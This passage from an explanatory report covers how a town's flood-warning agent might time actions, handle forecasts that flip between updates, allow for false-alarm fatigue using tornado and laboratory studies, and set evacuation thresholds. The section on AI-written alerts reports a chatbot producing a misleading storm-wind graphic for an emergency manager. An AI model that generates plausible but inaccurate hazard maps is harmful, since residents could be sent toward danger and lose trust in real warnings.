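| 0.9 m | 72% | 4.5% | about 26,700 |

With the same 15% forecast and the same costs, the agent should wait if tomorrow's forecast will be much more accurate, and book the crew today if it will be only slightly more accurate.

Few users can get the information this calculation needs. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) argues that forecast providers should consider publishing it. *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the average predicted position of Atlantic hurricanes moved sideways between forecasts issued 12 hours apart. It typically moved 80–90 km between the forecasts issued 5 and 4.5 days ahead, and about 50 km between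 those issued 3 and 2.5 days ahead. A port could use such figures to judge whether the next forecast is likely to change its decision.

### Tests on temperature and hurricane forecasts

Jewson and colleagues tested their method on ECMWF temperature forecasts for Stockholm, made 108 and 36 hours ahead. They fitted the corrections to the summers of 1979–1988 and tested the decisions on the 2,760 summer days of 1989–2018. "Bad weather" meant a temperature in the hottest 30% of the record. They varied the cost of acting late from 10% to 60% of the loss, and made acting late up to 1.6 times as expensive as acting early. They compared the method with three simpler rules:

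- ignore the earlier forecast and apply the cost-loss rule to the later one;
- apply the cost-loss rule to the earlier forecast and ignore the later one;
- apply the cost-loss rule to the earlier forecast, and again to the later one if the user hasn't yet acted.

The extended method did best in most settings, though applying the cost-loss rule twice sometimes did better when acting late cost 50% or 60% of the loss. Jewson and colleagues attribute these exceptions in the real data mostly to chance, because none of the simpler rules beat the extended method in 10,000 simulated cases that met all its assumptions. Its advantage in the simulations was largest when acting late cost little relative to the loss, and shrank as that cost rose.

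The benefit to a town is less certain for floods. The test used forecasts three days apart, partly to make the benefit easier to see, and hot days were common. Floods are much rarer. Rainfall also doesn't follow a bell curve, so a flood agent would need a different way to simulate tomorrow's forecast.

Hurricane preparation usually offers more than two chances to act. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, model a choice between protecting and waiting that comes up every six hours, with protection costing more the later it starts. They solve it by backward induction. This means finding the best choice at the last possible moment for every position the storm could be in, then using those answers to find the best choice six hours earlier, and so on back to the present. The resulting rule is to protect when

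*C* < *pL* − value of waiting.

In the first row of the two-day example, never acting costs 20 and waiting costs 5, so the value of waiting is 15. Acting today costs 10, but it would have to cost less than 5 to be better than waiting.

*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) estimates that, in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning for future forecasts would save up to 8% compared with reapplying the ordinary rule at each update. The figure is only a rough guide because the storms came from a simple model of past hurricane tracks. Still, it suggests that an agent can get most of the benefit by reapplying the ordinary rule at every update.

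### Small steps that make later action possible

So far the agent could act tomorrow without preparing today, but the full action often takes too long for that. Suppose the crew can put up the barrier tomorrow only if someone moves its parts to the street today, which costs 2. As in the two-day example, the loss is 100 and acting costs 10 today or 15 tomorrow. Tomorrow's forecast will again be either 0.6 or 0, so the chance that it will be 0.6 is *p*/0.6.

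The agent now has three choices. Doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, and putting up the barrier today costs 10. Moving the parts and waiting costs 2 + 15 × *p*/0.6, or 2 + 25*p*, on average. The cheapest choice depends on today's probability, *p*.

| Today's probability | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 2.7% | Do nothing |
| 2.7% to 32% | Move the parts and wait |
| Above 32% | Put up the barrier today |

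Without the small step, the agent would put up the barrier at any probability above 10%. With it, the agent starts preparing at a probability well below 10% but commits to the full cost only at one well above 10%. This is the case for staged action, which means taking cheap steps early and expensive ones only when the danger is clearer.

The small step's value comes entirely from the later decision it allows. At a probability of 0.2, the step cuts the average cost from 10 to 5, not counting its own cost of 2, so the agent should be willing to take it at any cost up to 5. If tomorrow's forecast could only be 0.25 or 0.15, waiting would cost 15 and the step would be worth nothing.

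A permanent improvement, such as storing the barrier beside the street, gives a similar saving every time a flood threatens. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) estimated this kind of benefit using US hurricane forecasts for 2014–2018. For decisions made 48 to 72 hours ahead, as evacuation decisions typically are, each six-hour cut in the required lead time could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. Emergency managers can therefore reduce false alarms by preparing faster, even if forecasts don't improve.

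An action also costs less on average if the agent can undo it. Suppose the town spends 10 on protection today and can recover 8 by cancelling tomorrow. If there is a two-in-three chance that tomorrow's forecast will be 0 and the town will cancel, acting today costs 10 − (2/3 × 8), or about 4.7 on average. That is slightly less than the 5 it costs to wait, so with this refund the agent should act today.

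### Ready, set, go

Humanitarian agencies act in stages over weeks or months. The "ready-set-go" approach, which the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre developed with the International Research Institute for Climate and Society, matches each stage of preparation to a type of forecast. As PreventionWeb describes it, a seasonal outlook for unusually heavy rain may prompt an agency to train volunteers and activate the local warning system. Forecasts for the following weeks guide further preparations, and short-range weather forecasts guide the final ones.

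The town could use the same approach. If the seasonal outlook is wet, it could service the gate motors, and if the forecast for the next fortnight is wet, it could check that enough crew will be available. The agent would move the barrier parts a day or two before the expected flood and close the gates in the last few hours. The early steps are useful even if the outlook is vague, because a serviced motor helps with any flood that season.

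Agencies often decide in advance what steps to take and how to fund them. PrepareCenter's *Plan Development* explains that the Red Cross's Early Action Protocols must define the triggers, responsibilities and funding for positioning supplies, preparing and acting. The World Food Programme used two triggers in Cuba before Hurricane Melissa in 2025, one for standby and one for action. According to allAfrica's *How Anticipatory Action Helps People Prepare As Extreme Weather Strikes*, the agency began a logistics operation when the data had reached the standby trigger and were approaching the action trigger.

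An agent with two triggers needs a record of how often the second follows the first. In the barrier example, if the parts are moved when the probability reaches 2.7%, full action follows only about one time in 22. An official who expected most standby alerts to end in action would wrongly conclude that the first trigger was too low.

### Switching back and forth between updates

An agent that decides afresh at every update may close the flood gates in the morning, open them in the evening and close them again the next day. Sometimes the danger has changed, but often the only change is in how many model runs show a flood. Suppose the true chance of a flood stays at 5%, and the agent closes the gates when at least 3 of 50 independent runs show one. By chance, the count will be 3 or more about 46% of the time, so the agent will reverse its decision at about half of all updates.

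Whole ensembles can also switch back and forth from one forecast to the next. For two days in August 2020, ECMWF's forecasts of Hurricane Laura's most likely landfall switched repeatedly between the western and central Gulf coast. This was the most extreme case for ECMWF's ensemble among the 139 cases that Richardson and colleagues examined, and the British and American ensembles didn't switch in the same way. An agent sending supplies to the most likely landfall could have redirected the trucks several times.

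One remedy is a persistence rule, where the agent changes its action only after several forecasts in a row agree, as EFAS once required for its notifications. Another is to set separate thresholds for starting and stopping, for example closing the gates when 3 or more runs show a flood and reopening them only when none do. The table compares these rules when the true chance of a flood stays at 5% and the agent gets a new set of runs at each update.

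| Rule | Average time between changes | Share of time closed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest count | 2 updates | 46% |
| Change only after two counts in a row agree | 6 updates | 43% |
| Close at 3 or more runs, reopen at 0 | 7 to 8 updates | 86% |

Both remedies make changes much rarer, but the persistence rule delays every response by at least one update, even when a real danger appears suddenly. With separate thresholds, the agent can close the gates immediately, but it keeps them closed longer.

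Agreement between successive forecasts is also weak evidence that they are right. Richardson and colleagues found no strong link between how much hurricane forecasts changed and how large their errors were. For forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation between the latest change and the error ranged from about zero to 0.42. The spread of the runs was usually a better guide to the error, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.67. A persistence rule can still help if the raw probabilities are poorly calibrated, as EFAS's early ones were, but an agent shouldn't assume a forecast is accurate because it has stayed steady.

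Richardson and colleagues suggest reducing the changes in the forecast itself by combining ensembles from several centres, or the last few forecasts from one centre. Averaging in older forecasts necessarily makes the probability steadier, but slows the agent's response to new information. Combining centres avoids that delay, and other studies have found that it improves hurricane track probabilities. Richardson and colleagues had not yet tested how much combining centres reduces the changes.

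The most direct remedy is to include the cost of switching in the decision. Closing the gates costs 15,000 and each day they stay closed costs 5,000, so the first day costs 20,000 in total. The threshold is therefore 5% for closing the gates but only 1.25% for keeping them closed. When the forecast probability is between the two, the agent should leave the gates as they are. The town's costs determine both thresholds, so nobody has to guess how far apart they should be.

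The agent should also consider whether it will have to close the gates again soon. If there is a 20% chance that it must close them tomorrow, reopening them today adds 0.2 × 15,000 = 3,000 to the expected cost. The threshold for reopening then falls to about 0.5%.

Some actions come in degrees, such as how many trucks to send. In *Valuing predictability*, Millner and Heyen (2017) study a decision-maker who can adjust such a choice at every forecast, when large adjustments cost disproportionately more than small ones. For example, if the cost in dollars is the square of the number of trucks moved in a day, moving ten at once costs $100, while moving five today and five tomorrow costs $50. Moving only five today also leaves fewer trucks to bring back if the forecast changes.

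Millner and Heyen also find that accurate short-range forecasts are often more valuable than accurate long-range ones, even when adjusting is expensive. Over 45 years, long-range hurricane forecasts improved the most, but for many users most of the added value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range. A town with fast gates should probably favour better forecasts for the next day over better ones for next week.

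### Solving the whole sequence

Research on bridge monitoring shows how an agent could plan for many future decisions at once. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) consider a manager who must repeatedly choose between keeping a bridge open and issuing a warning that closes it. The manager can't see the cracks and must infer their growth from sensor data. The method follows four steps at each decision.

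1. Update the probabilities of different crack depths with the latest measurements, using Bayes' theorem.
2. Simulate many possible futures, including the measurements that the sensors would record and the probabilities that would follow from them.
3. Find the warning threshold with the lowest average cost across those futures, counting both closures and collapses.
4. Warn if the current risk of failure is above that threshold. Otherwise keep the bridge open and repeat the process when new measurements arrive.

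The calculation extends the choice between acting and waiting to any number of steps. If *V* is the lowest expected cost from now on, then

*V*(now) is the smaller of the cost of warning now and the expected cost of waiting. The expected cost of waiting is the expected cost of failure before the next decision plus *γ*(1 − *q*) × the average of *V*(next), where *q* is the probability of failure before the next decision and *γ* is the discount factor for later costs.

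Here *q* is the chance that the bridge fails before the next decision, and *γ* is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. Solving this equation exactly is too slow, so Li and colleagues assume a constant threshold within each simulated future, then choose a new one at the next decision. They prove that this method never has a higher expected cost than a fixed threshold if the model is correct and the simulation has no error.

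For a Swedish bridge with a cracked steel member, the expected cost was €1.287 million if the warning threshold was updated and €3.31 million if it was fixed at the start. The fixed threshold would also have triggered the warning much later. These costs are calculated, and the test used five later sets of real measurements in place of forecasts. A manager at the time wouldn't have had those measurements, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

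The test on a Chinese cable-stayed bridge was more realistic because the method forecast the future measurements itself. It called for a warning about one cable in the 53rd month, and inspectors found broken wires in that cable in the sixth year. It gave no warning about a healthy cable nearby. One damaged cable and one healthy one are too few to estimate how often the method would miss damage or raise a false alarm.

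The results also depend heavily on the assumed costs. In the Swedish case, the method didn't recommend closing the bridge immediately, even after the member had cracked, because the calculated risk of failure was still low relative to the cost of closure. If the assumed cost of failure had been high enough, the method would have recommended an immediate warning.

The saving on the Swedish bridge, about 61%, is much larger than the 8% that Regnier and Harr estimated for hurricanes, but the two studies used different baselines. Li and colleagues compared their method with a threshold that stayed fixed as the bridge deteriorated, whereas Regnier and Harr's baseline already used every new forecast. The town's agent also uses every new forecast, so its gain from planning the whole sequence is probably closer to the hurricane figure.

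The town would need to change the method before using it. In the bridge model, a warning ends the sequence, but the town's gates can reopen, so its simulations would have to track whether the gates are open or closed. The simulations would also need realistic sequences of flood forecasts, which the town could draw from the archive it uses for back-tests. If planning the whole sequence saves little in these simulations, separate thresholds for closing and reopening would be easier to check and explain.

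## Allowing for people who stop responding after false alarms

A false alarm doesn't make the town's flood gates any less reliable, but it may lead some residents to ignore the next warning. This fall in response is called false-alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect. If it is large, the agent should warn less often than the cost-loss ratio suggests and accept more missed floods in return for a better response. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.)

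*Crying Wolf*, from the Australian research centre Bushfire CRC, describes the idea of warning fatigue as conventional wisdom. The size of the effect matters because a town that raises its warning threshold to prevent a problem it doesn't have will fail to warn people about real floods.

### How the response changes the best threshold

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60/$600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop responding after two or three false ones.

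To model this, let *q* be the compliance rate, the probability that people act on a warning. As before, *C* is the cost of acting, *L* is the loss that acting prevents and *p* is the forecast probability. Without a warning, the average cost is *pL*. With a warning, it is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. The warning therefore saves an average of

*q*(*pL* − *C*).

The best threshold is still *C*/*L* if *q* is the same at every threshold and only the people who respond bear the cost. A fixed cost, such as paying wardens to knock on doors, would raise the best threshold.

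The problem in the fable arises when *q* depends on the threshold. Roulston and Smith assume that people respond more when fewer warnings are false, so *q* rises with the threshold, *t*. In their simplest case, *q* = *t* and all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. Writing *c* for the cost-loss ratio, the average saving as a share of *L* is

*t* × [(1 − *t*²)/2 − *c*(1 − *t*)].

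The part in square brackets is what the warnings would save if everyone responded, and the *t* in front is the share of people who do. When *c* is close to zero, the saving is (*t* − *t*³)/2. This is largest when 1 − 3*t*² = 0, which gives *t* = 1/√3, or about 58%.

For any other ratio *c*, the best threshold is [2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)]/3. A ratio of 5% gives 58.2%, so a small cost of acting hardly changes the threshold. If acting costs almost nothing, warnings at a 58% threshold prevent 38% of the total loss, while warnings at a 5% threshold prevent only 5% because just one person in twenty responds.

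### Rare floods and intolerant residents

In that simplest case, the hazard occurs half the time. Roulston and Smith also examine rarer events, for which high forecast probabilities are less common. They make the frequency of each forecast probability *p* proportional to e^(−*αp*), where a larger *α* means a rarer event. They also set *q* = *t*^*λ*, where a larger *λ* means people are less tolerant of false alarms. If *λ* is zero, everyone always responds.

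Raising the threshold helps most when the hazard is common, protection costs little relative to the loss it prevents, and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and *λ* near 0.2, a threshold of about 30% can cut the average cost by more than half. But when events are rare and people are very intolerant, the best threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because these people respond only to near-certain warnings and forecasts of rare events seldom reach that level of certainty.

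This weakens the case for high thresholds in public warnings. Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings, close to the 58% result. Roulston and Smith calculate that fatigue could justify this threshold for extreme events only if the public were quite intolerant of false alarms, and it would then bring little benefit.

The rarest events in their calculations have a base rate of about 10%, five times that of the town's floods. Extending the model to a base rate of 2%, with a cost-loss ratio of 5% and *q* = *t*, gives a best threshold of 6%. Raising the threshold from 5% to 6% would reduce the average cost by less than 0.1%. However, the formula for rare events allows almost no forecasts above 20%, and a good flood forecast can be much higher.

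Suppose the agent warns residents to move their cars when a flood is likely enough. If everyone complies, each warning costs 4,000 in lost time and reduces the damage by 200,000 if a flood occurs, so the ordinary threshold for warning is a 2% chance of flooding. Over 1,000 wet-season days, a calibrated forecast puts the chance of flooding at 10% on 40 days, 60% on 20 days, and below 2% on the rest.

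| Agent warns at | Warnings | Floods warned of | False alarm ratio | Saving if everyone responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 60 | 16 | 73% | 2,960,000 |
| 60% only | 20 | 12 | 40% | 2,320,000 |

The actual saving is the last column multiplied by the compliance rate. Warning only at 60% is therefore better if it raises compliance by more than 28%, for example from 50% to above 64%. The town can use this test without knowing how compliance changes at every threshold.

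Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the relationship between false alarms and people's willingness to respond is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours, or react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best warning threshold would change over time. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* also accounts for users losing trust after repeated false alarms when it calculates a forecast's value.

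### Evidence from tornadoes and experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one design, volunteers expected an electric shock after three warnings spread over three minutes, and could protect themselves at any point before it. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective behaviour as separate responses to false alarms, which matters for the town because residents who feel less afraid may still move their cars. The experiments can't show how many would, because a threatened shock is too different from a flood.

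Most of the field evidence comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties where the false alarm ratio was higher, with other factors held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The result held when the ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. But casualty figures can't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the analysis missed.

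Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within about a month of one of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes, and asked what they had done. Where the county's official false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than casualty figures, though only 11% of the sampled households took part. The study also compared at most 17 different county ratios, so the estimate is less certain than one might expect from 804 households.

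*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such decline in an online survey of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. The county's official false alarm ratio had no detectable effect on whether people had acted on a past warning. People who perceived a higher ratio were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point. More than half of respondents said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning.

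*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey. As expected, people who thought the tornado warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes can damage trust, so a higher threshold for issuing warnings doesn't necessarily protect it.

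Only an experiment can vary false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the probability of frost was above 20%. A computer advised most of the students, and the researchers varied the probability at which it recommended salting. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of frost. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means that students followed the advice no more often than unadvised students would have matched it by chance.

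| Advice to salt at | False alarm ratio | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Compliance was lower at both the highest false alarm ratio and the lowest, where the advice missed many frosts. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or decision quality. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers call the results the first controlled evidence of a significant, though moderate, cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. The false alarm ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a larger change might have had a clearer effect.

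### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured both false alarms and people's responses in different ways.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Effect of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Recalled action | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Recalled action | None found |
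| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Recalled action | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Recalled action | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated intention | Less trust and less action |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Ratio set by researchers | Choices in a game | Less compliance at the highest ratio |

Official and perceived false alarm ratios are only weakly related. Lim's respondents estimated the ratio at 39% on average, while the actual average for their counties was about 87%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratios. In Trainor's survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. Ripberger and colleagues, however, found that perceptions partly reflected experience. The weak relationship makes it harder to explain why the official ratio affected behaviour in Trainor's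 study, though people may react to false alarms without counting them.

The surprising result for perceived ratios could have cause and effect reversed, because people who go to the basement at every warning have more reason to notice when no tornado comes. Lim's study also had limited variation in official ratios, which makes a real effect harder to detect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm.

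People disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and 7% described a siren test or malfunction. If a tornado passes two miles away, two households may disagree about whether the warning was a false alarm.

The size of the warning area also affects how many warnings seem false to residents. Suppose a town issues warnings for a whole district, half of them are followed by a flood, and each flood reaches one street in ten. The district's false alarm ratio is 50%, but an average street floods after only 5% of the warnings, so its residents experience a ratio of 95%. The official ratio can therefore look acceptable even when a family's street stays dry after nearly every warning.

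Some people who don't respond have no safe place to go, and fewer false alarms wouldn't give them one. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck Georgia within 12 hours in January 2017. The interviewees had followed the threat and weighed what to do, but many had nowhere safe to shelter. Most of the deaths were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The interviews can't show how common this is, but counting everyone who stayed put as complacent will exaggerate false-alarm fatigue.

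### Whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed events

We can apply Trainor's estimate to the choice between warning at 10% and warning only at 60% if we assume that false alarms caused the difference in behaviour. Cutting the town's false alarm ratio from 73% to 40% would nearly double the odds that a household responds. If 60% responded before, about 75% would respond afterwards, a relative rise of 24%. That is just short of the 28% needed to favour the higher threshold. If only 50% responded before, 66% would respond afterwards, a rise of 32%, and the higher threshold would be slightly better. The two policies are too close for us to tell from this evidence which is better.

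Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from casualty data. They suggest that the National Weather Service could not reduce deaths and injuries by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

The service later put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, partly because a survey after the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, found that frequent sirens had made residents complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the hit rate fell from 75% to 58%. If the missed tornadoes were as dangerous as the others, people would have had to respond to warnings 29% more often to make up for the lower hit rate. Trainor's estimate implies that a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio would raise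 the odds of responding by only about 6%. Some of the missed tornadoes were very weak, so the real loss was probably smaller, but it still looks larger than the gain.

A town can include fatigue in its threshold by putting a price on each false alarm. Let *k* be the future loss caused by the weaker response after one false alarm. The warning saves *q*(*pL* − *C*) now and has a probability of 1 − *p* of costing *k* later, so the agent should send it when

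*p* > (*qC* + *k*)/(*qL* + *k*).

Suppose 60% of residents move their cars when warned, and the agent warns of about three floods a year. If a false alarm lowers that share to 59% for a year, it costs about 1% of 200,000 in each flood, or 6,000 over the year.

| Fall in response after each false alarm | *k* | Threshold for warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 600 | 2.5% |
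| 1 percentage point | 6,000 | 6.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 30,000 | 21.6% |

Even a fairly strong effect leaves the threshold far below 58%. If false alarms make people more attentive, as many of Lim's respondents expected, *k* is negative and the threshold falls slightly below 2%. The town could estimate *k* by counting the cars left on the riverside street after each warning, although separating fatigue from chance would take several seasons.

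Fatigue can also delay a response without preventing it. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where a siren had given many false alarms. One resident said she would still feel panic at the sound, but would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. A survey might count her as responding, but in a flash flood the delay could be as dangerous as ignoring the siren.

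### Officials and operators who receive many alarms

An official who approves the agent's requests receives far more alarms than most residents do. In 1995, Getty and colleagues found in experiments that people responded more slowly to automated alarms when a larger share of them were false. Kerstholt and Passenier reported a similar pattern in 2000 among maritime students who used an automated system to identify disturbances.

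According to Lim and colleagues, James Bliss found that people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. In the earlier gate example, the agent closes the gates about 45 times in 1,000 days, and floods follow 16 of those closures, or 35%. If an official had to approve each closure and followed this pattern by approving a random 35% of them, the town would lose about 3.6 million of the 5.5 million that the agent saves. Every request would be worth approving, because each forecast is above the 5% threshold.

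Officials can also make the opposite mistake and trust a poor system too much. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may continue to rely on automated diagnosis when its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. It also notes that an operator who has seen many false alarms may be slow to react to the next alarm, while one who has seen misses may keep checking the instruments when no alarm sounds. This checking takes time, but it can reveal a flood the agent missed.

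The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether officials are checking the requests or whether the agent is wrong. The town could compare how often floods follow the requests an official approves with how often they follow the ones the official rejects. If the rates are equal, the official's review isn't separating good requests from bad ones. The comparison would require many requests, since floods follow only about a third of them.

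Operators in laboratory studies usually respond to alarms while doing another task, so the studies resemble a busy control room more than the situation of a mayor who receives one evacuation request a year. Unfamiliarity with the system may be a bigger problem for the mayor than alarm fatigue.

### Comparing the remedies

Stating the probability has the best experimental support. In the road-salting experiment, adding the probability to advice given at the correct 20% threshold raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30% without stating the probability reduced the cost only to about $1,033, and that reduction could easily be due to chance.

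A separate experiment, reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, supports this. Volunteers chose between paying for protection and risking a loss. Stating the probability was better than a flat recommendation at persuading them to take unusual precautions, because false certainty made the recommendation more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Flat recommendations were better at persuading people to carry on as normal. Giving both a probability and a recommendation captured most of the benefits of each.

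But low probabilities can discourage action. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, salting was the right choice when the chance of frost was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't. A resident who reads "5% chance of flooding" may leave the car where it is. Along with the number, the agent should give its advice and the reason for it, such as that moving a car takes ten minutes and a flood would destroy it.

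Smaller warning areas reduce the number of false alarms each household receives without raising the threshold. In 2007, the US National Weather Service switched from warning whole counties to warning only the parts in a storm's path. The town could do the same by warning only the streets that the predicted water level would reach. But if the forecast can't reliably distinguish one street from the next, some flooded households will get no warning. The agent should apply its threshold to each street's probability of flooding.

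Graded warnings let people respond at different levels, depending on how hard it is for them to act. The agent could send an advisory when the chance of flooding is 10% and an urgent warning when it is 60%. Then 40% of the urgent warnings would be false alarms, but residents would still receive a message before 16 of the 20 floods. This works only if people can tell the levels apart. Demuth and colleagues cite concerns that many Americans can't distinguish a tornado watch, which means tornadoes are possible, from a warning, which calls for immediate shelter.

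More vivid wording may do little to change how people respond. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned people standard warnings or warnings that also described the likely impacts. The impact warnings changed behaviour no more than the standard ones, but people responded more when the warning came closer to the event. For a simple action like moving a car, sending a reminder a few hours ahead may therefore work better for the agent than making Monday's message more alarming.

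Explaining a false alarm afterwards takes little effort, but few warning services do it systematically. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service had no mechanism for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. In the University College London briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies to give the reasons. According to Mackie, people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, though this doesn't necessarily apply to repeated false alarms.

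The evidence for explanations is weaker than the evidence for probabilities. Mackie's note gives no figure for the effect of explanations, and *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found little evidence that explaining how probabilities lead to recommendations can replace stating the probabilities. That explanation covered the method, however, and explaining what happened in a particular storm may work better. The agent could send residents a short message the next morning saying that the river had peaked 20 cm below the street, which would also show them how close the flood had come.

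### Trust in alerts written by AI

A language model can quickly write these messages in several languages and for each street. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that emergency managers often use jargon or leave out information the public needs. Most agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that its use is probably already widespread.

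In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, an Alabama meteorologist reported a misleading graphic that a county emergency manager had published. The manager had asked a chatbot to show where the storm might bring a jet of high winds. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the graphic did what the manager wanted but wasn't meteorologically accurate.

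An invented wind map that shows the danger in the wrong place differs from an ordinary false alarm because it was wrong from the start. Obvious mistakes may damage trust more, since *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people's reliance on automation can depend on how noticeable its errors are. About a third of Trainor's respondents thought of false alarms as warnings issued without good cause, which would include an invented map.

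The Alabama case doesn't show whether residents would respond less to an accurate alert if they knew that AI had written it. Little direct evidence exists, and an opinion poll would only partly settle the question, because what people say about false alarms often doesn't match what they do. The town could test it with routine messages, such as reminders to clear drains. It would send randomly chosen households the same text with or without a line saying that AI had written it, then compare how many in each group clear their drains. Until the town has a result, the agent can take the probability, place and time directly from the forecast and have the language model write only the surrounding text.

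## Deciding on evacuation, which can itself cause deaths

A warning to move the car costs a resident ten minutes if no flood comes. An evacuation can cost lives even if the river never rises, because people crash, collapse in hot traffic or go without medical care on the way. Before the town's agent recommends one, it has to weigh those deaths against the ones the flood would cause. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.)

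### Different thresholds for residents and patients

Assume for now that evacuation takes people completely out of the flood's reach. Let *s* be a person's chance of dying if they stay and the flood comes, and *e* their chance of dying because of the evacuation. Staying carries a risk of *ps* and leaving carries a risk of *e*, so leaving is safer when

*p* > *e*/*s*.

This is the cost-loss rule with deaths in place of money.

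| | Risk of dying if they stay and the flood comes | Risk of dying from evacuating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most residents | 0.5% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Frail patients | 10% | 3% | 30% |

Suppose there is a 15% chance of a flood deep enough to kill people across the whole riverside district, and the decision can't wait. The district has 12,000 ordinary residents and 600 frail patients.

| Who leaves | Expected deaths among residents | Expected deaths among patients | Total |
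|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Everybody | 0.6 | 18 | 18.6 |
| Residents only | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 |

Ordering everyone to evacuate would be slightly worse than issuing no order, but ordering everyone except the patients to leave would nearly halve the deaths. The best single threshold for the whole district would be 15.5%, which is far too high for the residents and about half what it should be for the patients.

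Preparation can lower these thresholds. If proper ambulances and a ready destination cut the patients' risk from moving to 1%, their threshold falls to 10%, so at 15% they should leave too. The expense of leaving raises the thresholds. If leaving costs each resident 200 in lodging and lost wages, and the council values preventing a death at 5 million, that expense is equivalent to a 0.004% risk of death. The residents' threshold then rises from 1% to 1.8%.

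### Deaths in the Hurricane Rita evacuation

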